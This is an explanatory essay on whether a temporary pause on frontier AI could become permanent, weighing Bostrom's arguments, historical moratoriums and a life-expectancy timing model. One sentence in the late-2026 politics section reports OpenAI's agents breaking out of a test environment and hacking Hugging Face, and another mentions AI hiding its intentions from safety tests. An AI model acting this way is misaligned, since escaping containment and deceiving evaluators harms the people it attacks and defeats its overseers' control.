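# The objection that an AI pause could become permanent

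## The objection and how Bostrom has stated it

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training or deploying the most capable AI systems, usually the general-purpose ones known as frontier AI. Its backers intend it to end, either on a set date or once some condition is met. They want more time before anyone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task, because nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control.

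Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously still object to a pause. They fear that it would never end, and that humanity would permanently lose the cures, wealth and protection that superintelligence could bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best-known person to have raised this objection. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the dangers of AI widely known, which is partly why people noticed when he began to worry publicly about the opposite mistake in 2023. He developed the objection further in a 2026 paper, and others have argued for it separately.

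### Calls for a halt

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop for at least six months training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Calls in 2025 went further. Chapter 8 of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposed ways to stop anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most mental work). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares demanded a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A statement that October asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

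In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged states to act without waiting for another warning shot. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounted that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, also in September asked the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly signed on. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised the safety researcher Christiano's narrower proposal that laboratories pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

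Some proposed pauses have an exit condition, meaning a stated date, test or decision that ends the pause. An indefinite pause has no fixed end date and may or may not last forever. Permanent relinquishment means that humanity never builds superintelligence, either because a law forbids it outright or because nobody ever lifts a pause. It can be hard to tell from the text of a proposal whether it calls for an indefinite pause or permanent relinquishment. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay.

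### Why a missing technology could be a catastrophe

Bostrom's reasons go back to his 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which defines an existential catastrophe as one that either brings Earth-originating intelligent life to an early end or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. Besides extinction, he counted permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. This could happen without a disaster, for example if a civilisation lived comfortably at roughly today's level for another hundred thousand years and then died out.

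How long the condition lasts is therefore essential. In his 2023 interview with UnHerd, a British online magazine, Bostrom said that civilisations have fallen before and others have risen after them, so a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it has "some sort of indefinite longevity". By the same test, thirty or even three hundred years without new frontier models would not be an existential catastrophe, provided that the pause ended and civilisation was still able to carry on.

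### "Permafrost": the 2023 interview

Bostrom, who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke to UnHerd's Florence Read in November 2023, shortly after the British government's AI summit and a White House executive order on AI. He spent most of the conversation on dangers: mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, regimes that nobody could overthrow, and the difficulty of steering a system smarter than its makers. When Read asked about the upside, he said that it was enormous, that every path to a really great future ran through machine superintelligence, and that never developing it would be tragic.

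Bostrom said that over the past year or so he had begun "slightly worrying" that the growing attention to AI's risks might overshoot and leave the world in what he called a permafrost, in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He thought this unlikely, but less so than a year earlier.

Bostrom described how AI could become so stigmatised that nobody can say anything good about it, leading to something close to a permanent ban. He said that people move in herds, and he feared "a big stampede to say negative things about AI". In a longer transcript of the recording, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reproduced in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he added that the stigma might pass on its own, but that governments could use AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship to lock in whatever orthodoxy prevailed five or ten years later. UnHerd's edited text leaves this step out. In the same transcript,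 Bostrom compared public alarm to a wrecking ball that nobody can control finely.

His evidence was thin, and he did not claim otherwise. He asked listeners to plot how public and official attitudes had changed over the previous year and extend the line for a few more years, at which point "we'll pretty much be there". He was extrapolating from a single unusual year, when most people first encountered a capable chatbot. Three years later there is no such ban, though calls for one have become louder and come from more powerful people.

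Bostrom also said twice that the world was still not worried enough. He thought the best level of concern was "slightly greater than what we currently have", and he wanted society to stop there. If concern rose too far, people might decide to wait a thousand years, and he doubted that civilisation would stay on track for that long. Something else, perhaps synthetic biology, might destroy it first, and he gave this as one reason for wanting AI to arrive before other dangerous technologies.

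### A change of emphasis, which the press took for a change of sides

Many readers took the interview as a recantation. Jordan Chase-Young, who posted the long transcript on Twitter, introduced it by saying that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* called the interview an "about-face". The economist Tyler Cowen linked to Chase-Young's post with the line "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist", mocking the investor Peter Thiel, who had used the word for Bostrom several times.

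The regret has some basis in the recording. When Read asked Bostrom whether he regretted his focus on risk, he began his answer with "Yeah, because". But the reasons he then gave support having had that focus. He said that for decades something like 10,000 people were building AI while about five were thinking about how to control it. Now that others had recognised the problem, he said, there was perhaps less need to add to the general concern. A moment later he repeated that there should be more concern than there was. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and thinks the danger is grave, said he could not see why someone with Bostrom's other beliefs should regret the work at all.

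Mowshowitz called Chase-Young's summary "highly misleading", but stopped short of calling it a lie. He estimated that the first four-fifths of the podcast was about risk. He found four claims in the widely quoted passage: never building AGI would be tragic, there is a small chance of that happening, Bostrom regrets his exclusive focus on risk, and AGI could help against dangers from biology and nanotechnology. He wrote that, apart from the regret, people who worry about AI say these things all the time. He did agree that Bostrom's emphasis had shifted a good deal since an older question-and-answer session, when Bostrom answered "not any time soon" to whether such an AI should be built. It seems fair to say that the emphasis had shifted, since Bostrom was now also warning against never building AGI, though he still thought the mistake he had long warned about was more likely.

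The Daily Beast's article bears this out. It reported that Bostrom considered concern still too low and prohibition still unlikely, then criticised him for rating a ban less probable than a hostile AI, a judgement it called ignorant of history. It probably would not have argued with him if he had come round to its view. People on the other side also read too much into his remarks. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Yudkowsky founded, replied as if Bostrom had seen "a strong chance" of overreaction. Bostrom had not said that, and Mowshowitz suspected that the excited framing had misled Bensinger about the size of the shift. The question was still being raised in July 2024, when an interview with Bostrom in the NonZero Newsletter included a segment titled "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?"

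### The 2026 paper

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper of February 2026, includes a brief but more formal statement of the objection. Most of the paper is about when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people who already exist count. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and calculates that even a high chance of disaster can be worth accepting for much longer lives. Near the end, he lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire, and permanence is the last. In this scenario, a moratorium that began as a brief measure "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent.

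That second variant goes beyond the 2023 interview, where the danger was that a stigma could grow strong enough to produce a ban. In Bostrom's 2026 argument, nobody has to decide against superintelligence, because a series of postponements, each reasonable to the people making it, would have the same result. Stigma still plays a part. He distinguishes pauses by who imposes them, and he expects a government moratorium to be more likely to outlast its purpose if it grows out of a political movement against AI than if officials adopt it on practical grounds.

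In many of the paper's scenarios, the best policy includes a pause of months or a few years, taken late, once developers have a system capable of AGI and can study it before deploying it widely. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a November 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he reportedly still backed short pauses for safety and called a permanent halt far-fetched but potentially catastrophic.

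A forum writer who goes by wolajacy (2026) went further than Bostrom in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that any attempt to pause now would probably mean that superintelligence never comes, and that this would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This version of the objection rules out even the short pauses that Bostrom recommends.

### The argument in three steps

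Both versions have the same skeleton:

1. A pause may never end.
2. Never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe.
3. So the chance that a pause never ends counts against starting one.

It is possible to test each step separately, and it is worth doing, because people get off at different places.

Whether a pause would end depends on politics, institutions and money. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. Wolajacy replies, in effect, that AI progress depends on a self-reinforcing cycle of investment that would be hard to restart. Mowshowitz doubts that societies lock themselves into anything permanently,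 and he attributes Bostrom's readiness to expect it to a philosopher's habit of thinking in permanent equilibria.

Surprisingly, the step of the objection that pause advocates contest least is the claim that never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe. Bensinger wrote in June 2022, more than a year before the UnHerd interview, that MIRI's leadership considered it "the worst catastrophe in history" if humanity never built AGI. Yudkowsky has said similar things. Many of the best-known advocates therefore cannot reject the objection at this step, though an advocate who thinks humanity would do perfectly well without superintelligence can.

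The step rests on two different moral grounds, and they change what "permanent" has to mean. Bostrom's earlier work takes an impersonal view, based on how a choice affects all lives, including those of possible future generations. On that view, a century's delay loses little compared with the whole future, and only a halt that never ends is a disaster. The 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, based on how a choice affects people who already exist. For nearly all of them, a hundred-year pause is as bad as an eternal one, since they will be dead before it ends. A pause must be at least as likely to outlast everyone now alive as to last forever, and is surely more likely to. Anyone who gives a probability that a pause would be permanent should therefore say which of the two they mean.

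The conclusion identifies only a possible harm of pausing and leaves open what the benefits are. How much this harm counts against a pause depends on how much the pause would add to the chance of permanent relinquishment, since a frightened public could turn against AI for good without one, for example after an accident that a pause might have prevented. Grace accepts that a world might stop AI too much, but thinks the stakes are minuscule compared with those of stopping it too little. Mowshowitz calls a future without AGI tragic, but "far less tragic than everyone dying".

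### How it differs from other objections to a pause

Critics more often say that a pause would not work because companies would continue in secret or move abroad, and less scrupulous developers or rival states would take the lead. Bostrom also lists these possibilities, but they involve developers evading a pause, whereas a pause could become permanent only if it were too effective. Mowshowitz complained of "whiplash" from hearing, sometimes from the same people, that nobody can stop AI and that the world is in danger of stopping it rather easily.

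Bostrom can list both objections without contradiction because different pauses may go wrong in different ways. Under tight global enforcement, development could not continue anywhere, so nothing would force the ban to end. Under loose enforcement, development would continue in the least cooperative countries. But a critic cannot press both objections at full strength against the same proposal, because someone who is sure that China would race ahead during an American pause has good reason to expect that pause to be short.

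Two further objections do not depend on the pause being permanent. Dwarkesh Patel answered Sanders's call with the question "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely, as Tech Times UK reported. Some also fear a compute overhang, in which computing power builds up during the pause and allows a sudden, dangerous jump in capability if the pause ends.

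## How likely a temporary pause is to become permanent

Few people have estimated how likely this is. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that had no fixed, predictable end date and delayed advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

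Barnett's range is the chance that such restrictions come about at all, including through an outright ban with no temporary pause before it, rather than the chance that a pause, once begun, drags on. He said that the restrictions need not last forever, so a fifteen-year delay would count. He gave no number for humanity never building advanced AI, and wrote that he did not find that outcome particularly plausible.

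If a pause has an even chance of lasting ten years, and its chance of ending stays the same from year to year, it has one chance in 1,024 of lasting a century. A pause is therefore likely to become permanent only if it gets harder to end as it ages. Some of the pressures that could prolong a pause build up over time, while others wear off.

### How a pause could drag on

Governments could make a pause permanent most directly by banning advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. Such a law would stand until there were enough votes to repeal it. Governments could also keep extending a temporary pause. Barnett expected this to happen by default, partly because people with other motives would support it, such as workers who fear for their jobs and people who like the world as it is.

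Rules can also amount to a ban without being called one. Barnett gives the example of American nuclear power, where building a reactor is legal but regulators can keep adding requirements, and capacity has barely grown since 1990. AI may soon have its own regulators. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body to test them. Either might be an ordinary safety check, but an agency that is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for cures that arrive on time always has a reason to require more testing.

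A demand for proof of safety could have the same effect. Barnett pointed out that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, since the main fear is that a system will hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that anyone could meet such a standard within decades. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, asks for less in *Stop!* (2026), a plea to developers. He wants "clear evidence that the systems are safe" before AI starts rapidly improving itself. Even that could take a long time to produce. In one of his timing models, Bostrom assumes that safety tests can identify a clearly terrible system but usually can't tell a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one. If real tests are like that, a regulator who insists on 1% will wait years for better tests. The pressure to prolong a pause should ease as safety research advances, unless people raise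 the standard just as fast.

Fear of a compute overhang would grow during a pause, because a longer pause sets up a bigger jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Barnett thought governments would foresee this and extend the pause again, making the problem worse. This mechanism looks the most like a trap, but a government could avoid it by raising the limits in small steps, or by restricting the supply of chips during the pause so that less of an overhang builds up.

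In a footnote, Bostrom suggests another mechanism, hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay reduces the weight people give to an imminent consequence much more than the weight they give to a distant one. His example is someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain this. Similarly, a government could sincerely plan to launch superintelligence in ten years, then postpone it again when the day came because the danger was now immediate.

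Endless delay is possible even if everyone is consistent. Suppose the people in charge are never very old or very sick, so each would personally do best by waiting a few decades. By then, a new group with its own reasons to wait will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries about it more where a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion, controls the timing.

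Wolajacy's argument is about money instead of law. On this account, only two forces drive AI forward: steady improvement in computer chips, and rapid growth in investment that depends on momentum and market mood. A pause would break the momentum and investors would leave, so only the chips would keep improving. As evidence that markets panic easily, wolajacy cites the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. But according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the market fell so far that President Trump stepped in to have Huang reinstated, which suggests the government would work hard to revive investment. The argument also doesn't explain why nobody would ever try again after a collapse. If chips keep improving, each attempt to restart costs less than the one before, and money did return after the AI winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s. A collapse of investment could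 still delay AI by decades, which matters a great deal to people alive now.

### Five precedents

Past restrictions on other activities have ended in very different ways.

| Restriction | Began | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | After an international conference on the risks | Most work resumed after the conference in February 1975; US guidelines followed in June 1976 |
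| US funding of gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Once the government had a new policy | Funding resumed in December 2017 |
| German nuclear moratorium | March 2011 | After three months | Parliament voted that June to close every reactor; the last shut in April 2023 |
| Commercial whaling | Agreed in 1982, in force from the 1985–86 season | Review by 1990 | Still in force |
| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | None | A president ordered its repeal in June 2025 |

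The recombinant DNA pause went about as well as a pause can. Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists worried that splicing genes might create dangerous microbes, so they asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, then met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safeguards that would let most of the work go ahead. The scientists who had paused their experiments wanted to resume them, and they had the main say in when it was safe to do so.

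Gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more transmissible or deadly, was paused for longer. The US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS after a series of mishaps at federal laboratories, and resumed funding once health officials had a process for reviewing projects. In May 2025, an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

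Barnett's example of a short moratorium that had a lasting effect is Germany. Three days after the Fukushima accident began, Angela Merkel's government suspended a recent decision to let reactors run for longer, and had the oldest ones shut down for three months. Those reactors never restarted, but the moratorium may not have contributed much to this. An earlier government had passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, Merkel's coalition had postponed the phase-out only a few months before Fukushima, and Germany's anti-nuclear movement was decades old. The country might well have returned to the phase-out without a moratorium.

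Whaling is better evidence for the objection. The International Whaling Commission set catch limits at zero and promised to reconsider by 1990, after assessing whale stocks. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994 but never used. By then many member states opposed killing whales however plentiful they were. In 2006 the members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but it stayed in place because lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes. That year, at least, the moratorium resembled a bad equilibrium, a stable situation that most people would prefer to leave but no single actor can or will end.

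The supersonic ban shows that a restriction can last half a century and still be reversible, though it was never meant to be temporary. Regulators imposed it because of sonic booms, and it stayed in place while engineers found ways to make the booms quieter. The 2025 order required the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban within 180 days and to finish new noise standards by mid-2027. No airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since Concorde retired in 2003.

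The only precedent for frontier AI itself is very short. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. That halt ended, but putting a finished model back on sale is much easier than restarting years of development.

These cases are not enough to establish a base rate. Four of the five restrictions began with a planned end or review, and two of those four ended roughly as planned. Even if the four were a random sample of all moratoriums in history, the 95% confidence interval for the share that overrun would be about 7% to 93%. They are not a random sample, because writers pick cases that are famous or that suit their argument. Short, uneventful pauses also leave few records, and people eventually stop thinking of a long ban as a pause.

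It can be unclear whether a past pause became permanent. Barnett lists the 1958 nuclear test moratorium among the temporary halts that became lasting bans, because a 1963 treaty prohibited tests above ground. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed within weeks, so the moratorium could equally count as a pause that collapsed.

A proper study would list every moratorium within some field and period and follow each one to its end. Nobody seems to have done this. AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has collected cases of people declining to pursue valuable technologies. These cases help to show that restraint is possible, but we can't use them to estimate how often restraint ends, because the collection only includes cases where it succeeded. The oldest of the five restrictions discussed here is little more than fifty years old,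 so none of them could show that a ban lasts forever.

### Whether people would want to restart

Grace expects a restart mainly because people do not forget about something so valuable. That is a good answer to the worry that a civilisation might forget about superintelligence. It is less convincing against the German and whaling cases, where nobody forgot and the restrictions lasted because their supporters had the votes to keep them, or enough to block a change.

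The value of a technology matters more as a motive, because it gives people a reason to campaign against a ban or evade it. Other products had replaced most uses of whale oil long before 1982, and Germany could get its electricity from other sources. Nothing else would do what superintelligence is supposed to do, so the pressure to restart should be far stronger than in any of the five cases. That pressure would be weaker if the public came to believe that the benefits were imaginary, or that no amount of research could make them safe to pursue.

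Grace also thinks that people with this worry trust the present too much. She writes that they seem to regard today's society as so much more "agentic", or capable of acting on its own judgement, than future ones that keeping power in today's hands is worth huge sacrifices. Her objection is fair if the fear is that later generations will freely choose to do without superintelligence, since they might know something that we don't. It doesn't apply if they want superintelligence and can't get it, just as the 33 countries that wanted the whaling moratorium gone in 2006 couldn't lift it.

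### Unenforceable and permanent at once

Barnett's own essay contains the strongest case that a pause would not become permanent. He argues that governments could hardly sustain one that long. He compares the problem to tax havens, which persist because small countries profit from them, even though most governments would like them gone. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more. Enforcement would also get harder every year because computing gets cheaper. Barnett notes that its price has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, a decade of ordinary progress could cancel the increase. He concludes that plausibly only a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades.

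He said that one could take this either as a reason to think an indefinite pause would fail or as a measure of how much harm it would take to make one succeed. Both readings should make anyone less enthusiastic about an indefinite pause, but only the first affects the estimate of how likely a pause is to become permanent, and it lowers that estimate.

The moratorium on commercial whaling shows that a ban can last even when some countries don't follow it. Norway hunts under a formal objection, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to hunt in its own waters, yet the moratorium still binds nearly everyone else. A ban on superintelligence could not last this way, because once a single country builds it, superintelligence exists, whatever the treaty says. A permanent pause would need nearly perfect enforcement everywhere, and the enforcement would have to get stricter as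 computers got cheaper. Critics who doubt that governments could manage this for even five years therefore have little reason to fear that a pause would become permanent.

The kind of pause most likely to last is a global one that governments enforce. As a rough estimate, such a pause might have a 50% chance of lasting ten years. If pauses become harder to end as they age, perhaps one in ten of those that reach ten years would last about a century, outlasting nearly everyone now alive. That is about fifty times as many as if the chance of ending stayed constant, but it still gives only a 5% chance overall. The chance of the pause lasting forever would be lower, perhaps 1% or less. These inputs are guesses, and each could be wrong by a factor of several. But for the 5% to rise to 10%, one in five of the pauses that reach ten years would have to last about a century.

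### The politics of late 2026

The odds also depend on who brings about the pause. Bostrom claims that a ban driven by mass anti-AI sentiment would be harder to lift than a technocratic one, and the five precedents fit this claim fairly well. Scientists and health officials ran the two short pauses, whereas public campaigns helped bring about the three long restrictions.

The recombinant DNA story contains a counterexample, however. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, ordered a three-month halt to the riskier experiments in the city, and later extended it. A panel of ordinary residents studied the question and recommended going ahead with extra safeguards, and the council let the work proceed in February 1977. This supports Grace's view that it is a mistake to treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that nobody should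 wake.

AI politics has so far been mostly technocratic. The White House's vetting plan and Hassabis's standards body are both examples, and the September proposal for a slowdown came from the companies. Parekh noted that neither Washington nor Beijing took it up. Dario Amodei proposed the slowdown but does not want a full stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland himself wants a pause as soon as possible, but would resume development if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, likewise defends pauses in which a company resumes training if others do not follow.

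But the popular kind is growing. Dozens of politicians around the world called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety fears in September, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). Some advocates would also welcome a permanent or nearly permanent pause. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a family of plans for a global pause that would ideally last decades, during which people might "fortify" it so that it could last indefinitely. If people with that aim designed the pause, it would be less likely to end than the precedents suggest.

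A pause may be more likely to become permanent if it follows a disaster. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wants a pause or an aggressive slowdown within six to twelve months, and favours seeking it from the laboratories or from California. He considers lobbying the federal government promising only after an incident about ten times as severe as this year's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the site. A federal pause after such an incident would resemble Germany's nuclear moratorium after Fukushima, because voters would be frightened and the government would be in a hurry. If Bostrom is right about stigma, that kind of pause is the most likely to outlast its purpose, so people who fear a permanent ban have some reason to prefer a limited pause that officials or companies arrange before a disaster.

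## What a permanent halt would cost, and how much risk of one is worth taking

Whether a 5% chance of a century-long halt is too high depends on how much harm the halt would do and how much the pause would improve safety. Bostrom's 2026 paper offers a way to measure both in years of life for people already alive.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person would live another 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40,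 which means x must be below about 97%.

The threshold is this high because nearly everyone who turns down the gamble dies within a few decades anyway. But the threshold applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, and most people who want a pause would rather launch later, at a lower risk.

### The timing formula

In an appendix, Bostrom lets the launch date vary. If superintelligence launches t years from now, the average person can expect to live this many more years:

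E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

- t is the number of years until launch.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p0 is the probability that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
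- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does. Waiting makes a good launch more likely, but fewer people live to see it.

The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year, that threshold is 9.8%. Below it, another year of waiting loses more life to ordinary deaths than it saves by reducing the risk. The best wait is a little over seven years if the risk starts at 50%, and about three years if it starts at 20%. If the risk starts at 5%, it is best to launch at once.

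Repeating this calculation every year would not lead to endless delay, though a commenter on the paper suspected it would. If the best plan today is to wait three years, the best plan next year will be a shorter wait, because the risk will have fallen while the 9.8% target stays the same. If a pause becomes permanent, the cause has to be something the formula leaves out, such as politics.

### Adding the chance that a pause never ends

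Bostrom assumes in his formula that the launch happens on schedule. He doesn't extend it to a pause that might never end, but this is easy to do. Let q be the probability that the pause never ends, in which case people get 40 years on average. The pause is then worth (1 − q) × E(t) + q × 40, and it beats launching now only if this exceeds E(0).

Take a five-year pause that cuts the risk by 20% a year, starting from 20%:

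1. Launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years.
2. After five years, the risk is 20% × 0.8^5 = 6.6%.
3. The average person has an 88.2% chance of living to see the launch, and lives 4.7 years in the meantime.
4. A pause that ends on time therefore gives 4.7 + 0.8825 × 0.9345 × 1,400, or about 1,159 years.
5. The pause pays only if q is below (1,159.2 − 1,120)/(1,159.2 − 40), which is 3.5%.

The limit is low because a pause that ends on time gains people 39 years, while one that never ends costs them 1,080.

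On the impersonal view, suppose that all that matters is whether humanity gets a great future, that never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, and that AI is the only danger. A pause is then worthwhile if (1 − q) × (1 − risk after the pause) is more than 1 − p0, where q is the chance that the pause becomes permanent and p0 is the initial risk. If the pause reduces the risk from 20% to 6.55%, q must be below 1 − 0.8/0.9345, or about 14%.

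| Risk if launched now | Risk after five years | Years of life, launching now | Years of life, pause that ends | Highest q worth taking, people alive now | Highest q worth taking, impersonal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 1,330 | 1,220 | None | 3% |
| 20% | 6.6% | 1,120 | 1,159 | 3.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 16.4% | 700 | 1,038 | 34% | 40% |

An enforced global pause has a roughly 5% chance of lasting about a century and perhaps a 1% chance or less of lasting forever. If the initial AI risk is 20%, the first figure is above the 3.5% limit that applies if only people now alive count, and the second is far below the impersonal limit of 14%. So the fear of permanence could be a good reason to reject such a pause for someone who counts only existing people and thinks the AI risk is moderate. It is a poor reason for someone who takes the impersonal view, unless they think the AI risk is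 very low.

For people now alive, though, an ordinary overrun may matter more than a permanent halt. The same kind of pause had an even chance of lasting ten years. At an initial risk of 20%, a ten-year pause that is certain to end gives 1,076 years, 44 fewer than launching now. At an initial risk of 50%, it gives 1,041, about the same as a five-year pause.

The assumption that safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year is a guess. As Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. If the risk fell by 10% a year, people would lose 26 years from the five-year pause that starts from a 20% risk, even if the pause were certain to end. If it fell by 50% a year, the same pause would be worth taking with up to a 9% chance of becoming permanent. Gan uses a much more hopeful estimate, fitted to the judgements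 of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, that a laboratory putting all its computing power into safety research could halve the danger in 2.9 months. At that speed, a pause of about a year would provide most of the benefit.

Gan also separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of running existing ones, which continues during a pause. Bostrom's formula has no term for the second danger, so it makes waiting look somewhat better than it is.

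### What "permanent" means on each view

By the formula, people alive now would live another 224 years on average under an eighty-year ban, even if the AI risk fell to zero by the end of it. They would live another 40 years if superintelligence never came, and 1,400 after a safe launch today. Compared with that safe launch, the eighty-year ban would lose about 86% as many years of life as a permanent one. The real loss would be greater, because the formula assumes the same death rate at every age and so overestimates how many people would still be alive after eighty years, at one in seven.

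*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the classic argument that such a delay loses little of the future's value on the impersonal view. Bostrom estimated that if each star in the Virgo Supercluster, our region of the universe, could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling space would forfeit more than ten trillion possible lives. He still concluded that safety mattered far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can affect last for years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years.

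That conclusion was for utilitarians who want the most total well-being, no matter whose it is. In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that people who care mainly about those already alive must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age, and should put more emphasis on speed. The 2026 model quantifies this point, which he had made 23 years earlier.

On the impersonal view, a long ban loses little only if nothing else destroys humanity first. If other existential catastrophes had a combined chance of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 92% chance of surviving eighty years but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. These other dangers matter much less for short pauses. With an initial risk of 20%, the impersonal limit for the five-year pause would fall only from 14% to 10%, even if the other dangers came to 1% a year and superintelligence would have removed them.

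Bostrom worried in 2023 about a thousand-year wait partly because of the order in which technologies might arrive. He told UnHerd that humanity might first develop and survive very advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), and still have to survive AI. If AI came first and went well, it could handle the other two dangers, so humanity would face one great risk instead of three. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of causing extinction. The total risk is then about 27% if AI comes last and 10% if it comes first.

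He added that it is more complicated than this, because people need time to prepare for AI. If waiting cut the AI risk from 30% to 5%, it would be safer for AI to come last, with a total risk of 23% rather than 30%. The argument also works only if the other technologies arrive during the pause. That is unlikely in five years but quite plausible in eighty, unless they depend on advanced AI, in which case the pause would delay them too. So the argument is a much better reason to avoid a very long ban than to avoid a short pause.

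### Whose interests, and who decides

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacked Bostrom's 2026 paper in *Full speed ahead!*, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI. His first objection is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom says he has postponed the impersonal analysis, but Häggström regards this as a way to avoid responsibility, because Bostrom can respond to any charge of recklessness by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should answer for choosing to publish this half first.

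Bostrom had answered similar complaints in the comments under his paper. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more complex view, which made it worth studying separately. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, he replied that this was plausible, and it had already begun to happen. In the month the paper came out, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026), though he did mention a possible pause near the end.

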